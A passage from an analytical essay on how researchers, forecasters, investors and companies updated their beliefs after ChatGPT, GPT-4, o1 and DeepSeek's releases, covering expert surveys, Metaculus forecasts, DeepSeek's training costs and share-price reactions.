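Developers without a search business had no advertising to protect, so they offer a partial test of whether that motive explains holding back. Anthropic had no profitable product to defend, but it still held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, used for safety research and did not release until March 2023. Its stated reason was safety, which suggests a third explanation, that some developers thought the systems were not ready or did not want to start a race. SiliconANGLE's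 *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) likewise describes Google's executives as publicly cautious about new AI features.

Google also had a commercial reason for caution. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after the press noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. A start-up could make the same mistake and lose little. The risks to Google's reputation and to its advertising both come from having a large business to lose, so the safe option, in this wider sense, is the more convincing explanation. But much of the support for it comes from press reports written after ChatGPT succeeded, when fear of losing advertising was the obvious story to tell.

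Moving second hurt Google less than the alarm in December 2022 implied. Three years later, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" because of the progress of Google's Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Evidently, a follower with Google's researchers, computers and existing users could still gain a lot. Smaller latecomers may have had much less to gain.

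### What AI researchers changed their minds about

The best measure of how researchers' beliefs changed comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August of that year, before ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated most of the questions in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

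| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

The 13-year change is real, but 2047 is a date calculated from all the researchers' answers, not the date given by the median researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The wording of the questions also matters. In 2023, people asked for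 the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by particular years put it 34 years away. Both figures were shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the direction of the change does not depend on the wording.

The 2023 survey also drew on a wider sample, covering authors from six conferences and journals, compared with two conferences in 2022. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably explains little of the shift. Only 15% of the people they contacted replied, but they found no sign that this distorted the results much.

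ChatGPT's effect is harder to separate from that of the releases that followed it. By October 2023, researchers had also seen GPT-4, Bard, Bing's chatbot and two versions of Claude. GPT-4 was an advance in capability, so it was a better reason than ChatGPT to expect human-level AI sooner. The surveys measure how much beliefs changed over fourteen months, but they can't isolate the effect of any one release.

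Both surveys asked researchers when each of the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, would have a 50% chance of being feasible. On average, the dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks they moved later. Researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, so there was less room for the dates to fall. Even so, the result is puzzling, because researchers who had learned in detail that current methods worked better than expected should have moved most of the dates earlier.

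Chatbots may have persuaded researchers that a single system could do many different things, which would affect a forecast about all tasks together more than a forecast about any one task. Alternatively, the publicity may have made human-level AI seem closer without leading researchers to reassess the steps towards it.

The earlier surveys lend some support to the second possibility. The pooled date was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a date of 2060. Language models improved enormously during those years, and developers published much of their methodology, yet the forecast barely moved until everyone could try a product. Researchers may have reacted late to progress they could have followed in the technical literature.

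Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their views on what would happen after it hardly changed, and they did not expect it to be more dangerous or disruptive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI.

### How public forecasts moved

Researchers answered the surveys more than a year apart, but forecasters on the website Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time. Two of its questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is capable across many fields, and one sets a stricter standard for it than the other.

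In the spring of 2022, the Metaculus forecast for the demanding version of AGI was mid-2057. By October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT, it was 2040, according to Hadshar, who analysed AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. By March 24, 2023, ten days after GPT-4, it was about ten years away, according to Leong's (2023) *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of October 2031.

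About 17 years of the nearly 26-year fall therefore came before anyone outside OpenAI had seen ChatGPT. Forecasters in a tournament that year attributed much of the earlier fall to new models, including Google's LaMDA and the image generator Stable Diffusion. People who followed AI closely had responded to technical progress as it appeared, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 together accounted for only the last third of the change.

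The forecast for the weaker version stood at 2028 just before ChatGPT, fell to about mid-2025 by March 2023, and was later back at April 2028 in an undated Metaculus estimate. Forecasters may have overreacted in early 2023, but the question requires a system to pass specific tests, so the date can slip simply because nobody has run them. A comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* reports an earlier swing, from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. Forecasts on such a website can also move because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

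Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, hardly reacted at first. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, they gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, they gave 3%. Some of them replied before ChatGPT came out, and the question extends far into the future, so this is only weak evidence that the release did not change their views.

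Forecasters also disagreed widely. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. In a January 2023 update, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety was answering a different question, since it defined AGI as a system that could pass for a highly able human under hostile questioning. It had also seen ChatGPT, whereas the tournament's forecasters made their last revisions a month before its release. Within the tournament, where everyone answered the same question by the same deadline, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

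### Whether people updated too little

As in the bandit model, new evidence should leave a well-founded forecast unchanged on average. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, although a run of real surprises can also produce one.

Before ChatGPT, AI researchers did not generally underestimate the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared researchers' forecasts in the 2016 survey with events and judged them "just right" overall across the survey's 32 milestones. Language models were an exception, and Planned Obsolescence found that their progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

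Forecasts made since ChatGPT's release have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Many of the predictions came from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

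| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
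| Share of work tasks done with AI, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most on both tests. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

Several of these misses have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so several forecasts were too low. Someone who gave each trend an equal chance would have made the same forecasts without ignoring any evidence.

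Other forecasters, who predicted only one year ahead, seem to have done better than those who predicted further ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on two tests of computer use and programming, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

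The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts already assumed rapid progress, has also moved its dates earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and called the recent acceleration "very unexpected". Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

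Researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already available, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues predicted that AI would solve long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was about 2054. Todd also says that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

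Researchers who began with a very late date could have updated correctly on ChatGPT and still been wrong by decades, because a fluent chatbot was poor evidence about whether AI could prove new theorems. Their forecast in the December 2024 survey is harder to excuse. The date was no earlier than it had been a year before, even though OpenAI had since released o1, a model trained to reason through problems at length, and AI's results on difficult mathematics were improving quickly.

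## What changed after DeepSeek's 2025 releases

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, which had released a model about as good as OpenAI's o1 and reported a very low training cost. DeepSeek's models changed beliefs about what a capable model costs to train and which companies could train one, whereas ChatGPT had mainly changed beliefs about demand.

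| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, a general-purpose language model, with a technical report |
| January 20, 2025 | It releases R1, a reasoning model built on V3 |
| January 27 | US technology shares fall |
| March | DeepSeek updates V3 |
| May 28 | It updates R1 |
| August 21 | It releases V3.1 |
| September 17 | *Nature* publishes the peer-reviewed R1 paper |
| September 29 | DeepSeek releases an experimental version of V3.2 |
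| December 1 | It releases the full V3.2 |

### What DeepSeek showed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat other open models and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it scored lower than those two on factual questions in English.

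OpenAI's o1 had already shown in 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, but OpenAI kept the method secret. DeepSeek published one. In the experiment that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls R1-Zero, the team gave the V3 base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model produced 16 answers to each problem and received a reward for correct ones, with no human examples of good reasoning to imitate. The training then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

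A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. The method saves computation because it needs no second network to estimate how well the model should have done.

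R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training to make R1, which scored 79.8%. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on par with o1, and let anyone download, modify and sell it. But R1 improved little on V3 at software engineering, and it could not use tools such as search engines.

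The team first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters. The good results gave it the confidence to use a model more than 20 times as large, where the method also worked. Other laboratories could then test the method on their own models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, a referee of the *Nature* paper, said these attempts suggested the method was good enough to produce strong reasoning by itself.

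### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek estimated that V3 cost $5.6 million by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people took this to be the cost of R1, for which DeepSeek published a separate figure eight months later in the *Nature* paper.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
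| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its training cost figure excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. V3's final training stage used an early R1 model, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for that stage are probably too few to include training the R1 model.

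The $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of what the bandit model calls experimentation. A developer that doesn't know which design will work also has to pay for the failures, while one that copies a published design pays mainly for the final run. The figure is therefore closer to what V3 would cost a follower than to what it cost DeepSeek.

The figure for the final run is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model with V3's size and training data should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

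Comparisons with American models were often unfair, because they set one training run against a company's whole budget. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of similar ability. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama's computation, about 30 times the figure for V3. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, only 11 times V3's total. The rest of the difference comes from the price per hour. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million.

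A known design choice can account for nearly all of that elevenfold difference. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek achieved comparable performance with far fewer active parameters. It described how, and any other developer could try the same design.

### Two explanations for one result

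Outsiders saw a company match OpenAI's model while reporting very low costs. One explanation is that anyone can train such a model cheaply. Another is that DeepSeek had resources it did not disclose, such as additional chips.

Suppose an observer initially gave each explanation a 20% probability and treated the two as independent. DeepSeek has a 90% chance of matching the leader at a low reported cost if at least one explanation is true, and a 5% chance if neither is. The table below applies these numbers to 1,000 imaginary cases.

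| What is true | Cases | Cases in which DeepSeek matches the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap training and undisclosed resources | 40 | 36 |
| Cheap training only | 160 | 144 |
| Undisclosed resources only | 160 | 144 |
| Neither | 640 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **356** |

Cheap training is possible in 180 of the 356 cases in which DeepSeek matches the leader, so after seeing a match, the observer should raise the probability that cheap training is possible from 0.2 to about 0.51. The probability that DeepSeek has undisclosed resources also rises to about 0.51.

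If an investigation confirms the undisclosed resources, 180 cases remain. Of these, 36 also involve cheap training, so the belief in cheap training returns to 0.2. The resources are enough to explain DeepSeek's success, so that success is no longer evidence of cheap training. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If the investigation instead rules out undisclosed resources, the belief in cheap training rises to 0.82. Most real evidence is less decisive. Evidence that raised the probability of undisclosed resources from 0.51 to 0.8 would lower the belief in cheap training to 0.32.

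The result also depends on how likely DeepSeek's success would be if neither explanation were true. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 matched American models that were seven to ten months older. If so, DeepSeek's low costs were partly to be expected. If the chance of success with neither explanation were 30% instead of 5%, the belief in cheap training would rise only to 0.35. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek, but anyone could check his argument against the costs of older models without trusting Anthropic.

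Observers also had separate evidence about each explanation. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that US officials and developers had long claimed that DeepSeek depended on smuggled Nvidia chips or on chips it used illegally in other Asian countries. If that is true, it helps explain how DeepSeek could carry out its research. It is weaker evidence about the cost of the final training run, since outsiders could estimate its computation from V3's design and the reported amount of training text. An observer could reasonably conclude that the research behind V3 was expensive, even though training the model again would be cheap.

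A third explanation is that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI suggested this on January 29. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such answers on purpose. This affects what others can infer from DeepSeek's low costs, because if those costs depend on copying a leader, followers can match them but the leader can't.

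### Who lost and who gained on January 27

Taboga collected figures on how share prices changed between the close on Friday, January 24, and the close on Monday, January 27.

| Company or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
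| Alibaba | +2.9% |

The largest losses were among companies that sell what AI training requires, including electricity suppliers such as Vistra and Constellation. DeepSeek's direct competitors did better, and Meta, which buys enormous numbers of chips and gives its models away, gained. This suggests that investors reacted more to the idea that AI needs fewer chips than to the arrival of a new competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so share prices provide little evidence of how investors judged the developers closest to DeepSeek.

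In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) looked for gains among companies that use AI. The study divided American companies by whether they had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors in 2023 and 2024, and measured their abnormal returns, the part of the change in share price that general market movements don't explain. Between January 21 and 28, companies that had mentioned generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, a gain worth about $200 billion in total. Developers of generative AI and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

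The users' gains did not reverse over the next month, and they were larger for companies short of money, which would benefit most from a cheap model. The gains may have had other causes, because companies that talk about AI differ from others in many ways and the period began the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Zhao found no such gain among companies that had talked about tariffs, which makes his trade policy a less likely cause.

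Nvidia's fall required investors to believe two things: that training could be cheap, and that cheap training would be bad for Nvidia. Suppose their belief in cheap training rose from 0.2 to 0.51, as in the example, and that cheap training would reduce Nvidia's value by a fraction L. The shares should then fall to

(1 − 0.51L) / (1 − 0.2L)

of their earlier price. For this to equal 0.83, L has to be about one half. DeepSeek's models were evidence that training could be cheap, but they were no evidence that cheap training would halve the value of the main chip supplier. An observer might just as well have expected lower costs to increase the use of AI so much that developers bought more chips.

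Even at the time, some analysts expected demand for chips to hold up. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* quotes the strategist Brian Colello, who left his valuation of Nvidia unchanged. He doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans, because they wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply.

### A month between the paper and the fall

DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December, about a month before the fall in prices. It released R1 on January 20, and four trading days passed before prices moved much. If investors had absorbed the news as it appeared, most of the change should have come in late December or on January 21.

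R1 was new information, since V3 had matched general-purpose models but not o1. Very little new information about training costs appeared between January 20 and 27. During that week, the DeepSeek app reached the top of Apple's US chart, and Fortune (2025) reported that "buzz grew over the weekend" about the model's low cost. The app's popularity was good evidence that people liked the model, but not of how many chips DeepSeek had needed.

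Attention explains the timing better. Zhao found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day R1 was released and climbed to a peak on January 28. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers noticed immediately, while the wider public's interest peaked a week later.

A more charitable explanation, that investors were waiting for specialists to try the model and examine its cost claims, probably doesn't account for the one-day fall in prices. Waiting may have been sensible, since few investors could judge a technical report. But many researchers had been able to check V3 since December, and careful checking would probably have moved prices gradually. It would also have revealed what the $5.6 million left out, which was a reason for a smaller fall.

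A large price change therefore doesn't reliably show how much investors learned that day. Much of the change on January 27 may have been a late response to December's report. Because of the delay, a study of only the first trading day after R1's release would have missed most of the fall. A study that begins on January 21, as Zhao's does, also leaves out any earlier response to V3.

Investors reacted much faster to the next comparable release. Taboga points out that prices moved almost immediately when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. By then, many more investors were watching Chinese developers.

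### What the technology companies did

The largest technology companies' spending plans are better evidence than share prices of what well-informed people believed, because these companies had researchers who could read DeepSeek's papers and test its models. If their executives had shared the fears of Nvidia's investors, they would have cut spending on data centres. According to the companies' announcements, their plans for capital spending developed as follows.

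| Company | Plan before the fall | Plan after it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $60–65 billion for 2025 (January 24) | unchanged on January 29; $64–72 billion by April 30 |
| Microsoft | about $80 billion for the year to June 2025 (January 3) | unchanged |
| Alphabet | no figure for 2025 | $75 billion (February 4), compared with $53 billion spent in 2024 |
| Amazon | no figure for 2025 | about $100 billion (February 6), compared with $83 billion spent in 2024 |

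None of the four companies announced a spending cut. The lack of cuts in the first few weeks is weak evidence, because companies order chips and buildings well in advance and can't easily cancel them. Meta's increase in April is stronger evidence, because its researchers had had three months to study R1. In January 2026, analysts expected the four companies to spend about $475 billion that year, according to a retrospective in Insurance Journal.

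These companies may have believed that models could be trained cheaply and spent more because of it. If a method gets more out of each chip, a company that already wants to be ahead has more reason to buy chips. Mark Zuckerberg said on January 29 that Meta was still digesting DeepSeek's advances and hoped to adopt some of them. He also said that heavy investment in infrastructure would be an advantage over time. Press reports that week said several teams of Meta engineers were trying to find out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply.

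OpenAI responded partly by cutting prices. In early February, the *Brief analysis* reported two cuts in recent days and described OpenAI's January 31 release of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, as a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek can only have affected the timing and terms of its release. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019. Gordon writes that DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to release them.

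A company could cut prices or release open models in response to a competitor without changing its beliefs about the technology. Higher spending on chips is harder to explain that way. It suggests that the companies expected more computing power to keep improving their models or attracting customers, even if each model became cheaper to train.

### Governments and Chinese investors

On the day of the fall, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If anyone can train a near-frontier model with few chips, those restrictions will achieve less. If DeepSeek instead succeeded with smuggled chips, the restrictions might work but need better enforcement.

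Both supporters and critics of export controls could cite DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing near-frontier models. But it also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Gordon suggests that the controls may even have helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become efficient. These statements are compatible, since a shortage of chips makes efficiency more valuable, and an efficient developer can still do more with more chips.

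In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. Trade negotiations with China influenced both decisions, so they are weak evidence of how officials had changed their beliefs about training costs.

Other governments restricted DeepSeek because of concerns about what might happen to users' data, which are unrelated to the cost of training. Australia banned its products from federal government systems on February 4, 2025, and the Czech government introduced a similar restriction in July, according to Taboga. A proposed US law to keep federal agencies from using Chinese AI had not passed by August 2026.

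In China, the releases raised confidence in the country's own companies. Zhao found a larger effect on the share prices of AI-exposed companies there than in the United States. Zhao also asked listed Chinese companies about DeepSeek through websites where investors can write to them. Of the 925 that replied, 23% had deployed DeepSeek's models and a further 32% planned to. Companies keen to look modern may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages for Chinese companies in general are probably lower.

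The government also showed its support. On February 17, 2025, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with leading entrepreneurs. Investors returned to Chinese technology shares, which had done badly for years. Two AI developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (listed as Knowledge Atlas), sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late April their share prices had risen by 370% and 700%, respectively.

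Chinese investors may have drawn the better-supported conclusion, because the releases were direct evidence that at least one Chinese company could come close to the leading American models. Inferring from this that demand for chips would fall required another assumption.

### Whether investors overreacted

Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the next day, and *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) quoted the view that day that the reaction was "overdone". By January 2026, the shares had risen 58% from their level after the fall, according to the *Insurance Journal* retrospective, which called the idea that AI had become much cheaper and easier to develop "largely a mirage so far". At the World Economic Forum that month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction".

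Hassabis leads a competitor of DeepSeek and had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's success, but Nvidia's sales support his claim. Taboga puts Nvidia's revenue at $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same period a year later.

Taboga explains this growth by the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. If a task costs a tenth as much, total spending rises when people perform more than ten times as many tasks. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026.

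These figures fit the explanation but do not establish it. Reasoning models and agents produce far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots, and use would have grown quickly even if DeepSeek had never released R1. OpenRouter also serves mainly software developers who are willing to switch models, so its growth may not be typical. The figures do rule out the forecast behind the fall, that cheaper models would soon shrink the market for chips.

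Investors can use their evidence correctly and still make a forecast that turns out wrong. In the example above, they gave cheap training a probability of 0.51 and thought it would halve Nvidia's value. If they later learned that it would do no harm, the shares should have risen by about a third from their low. That would account for more than half of the 58% rise, and ordinary growth would account for the rest.

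The better argument that investors overreacted is based on what they could have known at the time. DeepSeek had stated in December that its figure left out research costs. Meta had announced its spending plan on the last trading day before the fall, four days after R1's release. Analysts such as Colello were already explaining why cheaper models might not reduce demand for chips.

Nvidia's later share price is weaker evidence than the retrospectives implied. *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) reports that the shares fell 9.26% in a day in early November 2026 and were down for the year. A retrospective written that week would have described a less impressive recovery, even though nothing new had come to light about DeepSeek's 2025 models. Revenue and chip orders are a better test of the forecast, because share prices also reflect expectations about later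 years.

### Right about China, wrong about chips

Investors who were wrong about chips may still have been right that Chinese developers were closer to American ones than previously thought. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 made it much harder for American executives to believe that Chinese developers were far behind and that export controls would keep them there. Later releases supported this shift. In April 2026 DeepSeek said its newest model was only three to six months behind the best American ones, and in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third among all models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

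Customers changed their behaviour too. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later, but only 23% by July 2026. Their traffic grew nearly fortyfold over the whole period, but the market grew faster. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. Because the American companies' share barely fell in the first year, R1 alone probably attracted fewer customers than the many Chinese models that followed it.

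The evidence about DeepSeek as a company is more mixed. DeepSeek took 15 months after R1 to release its next major model, and by then Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI had all produced strong open models. Observers were right to conclude in January 2025 that Chinese developers could compete near the frontier, but there was less support for the conclusion that DeepSeek had a unique ability that would keep it ahead of other Chinese companies. DeepSeek had published its methods, which made R1's success easier for others to repeat and should have favoured the first conclusion.

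### The reaction to the 2026 releases

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. The larger version cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. The price gap was again large, but this time American markets hardly reacted. The biggest movements were in Hong Kong, where MiniMax and Zhipu AI fell by more than 9%. SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10% because DeepSeek said it had used those chips to train V4. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the release as a step towards independence from Nvidia.

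Investors had less to learn from V4. In the bandit model, a success changes beliefs most when players doubt that it is possible. If investors already thought it 95% likely that a Chinese company could produce a cheap model near the frontier, another such model could raise that belief by at most 5 percentage points. They were less sure whether Chinese chips could train one, and prices moved in response to what V4 suggested about that.

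Share prices fell overall by almost the same amount after Kimi K3 as after R1, but different companies lost the most.

| | After R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | After Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 cost customers about one twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview. Kimi K3 was much closer in price to its rivals. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of tests on it, 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. R1 therefore changed beliefs about what AI costs to produce, while Kimi K3 mostly showed that customers had one more capable supplier. The companies with most to lose from another supplier were Chinese developers that sold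 similar models and had few other products. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by less than 1.5%.

This explanation fits the pattern, but Taboga does not claim to have isolated the effect of either release. In July 2026 investors were also reacting to company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Two of the companies that lost most in 2026 had no listed shares in 2025, so nobody can know how R1 would have affected their share prices.

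In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, and investors repeated some of the reasoning of January 2025. The company said the model needed only a quarter as much memory as its predecessor for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text a model is processing. On September 11 shares in the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by 3.5% and 2.2%. *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (Taipei Times, 2026) linked the falls to doubts about demand. Weak American technology shares, higher bond yields and rising oil prices also contributed, according to *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026). The saving applied only to the cache, and some analysts expected cheaper AI to increase total demand for memory, which would be another case of the Jevons paradox.

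## Whether AI developers wait for and copy each other

Share prices show how investors judged a rival's models, but not whether developers hold back their own research in the hope that a rival will do it first. Developers rarely reveal how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders have to look for this free-riding in indirect evidence, such as how quickly other developers followed a clear success, how far behind they remain, and roughly how much each developer spends.

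### How developers followed o1

The clearest example is OpenAI's o1, a language model announced on September 12, 2024, and trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that performance "consistently improves" with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI did not explain the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

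Rivals learned that the approach worked and that extra computing power improved the results, but they had to work out the method themselves. Several released reasoning models within six months.

| Developer | Early reasoning model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite (preview) | November 2024 |
| Alibaba | QwQ (preview) | November 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 |
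| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |

In the first version of their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers credited o1 with being the first to improve answers by lengthening a model's reasoning. They wrote that none of the earlier public attempts, which included searching over possible solutions and scoring each step of an argument, had matched o1. DeepSeek already knew about these methods, but it learned from o1 that a much better result was possible.

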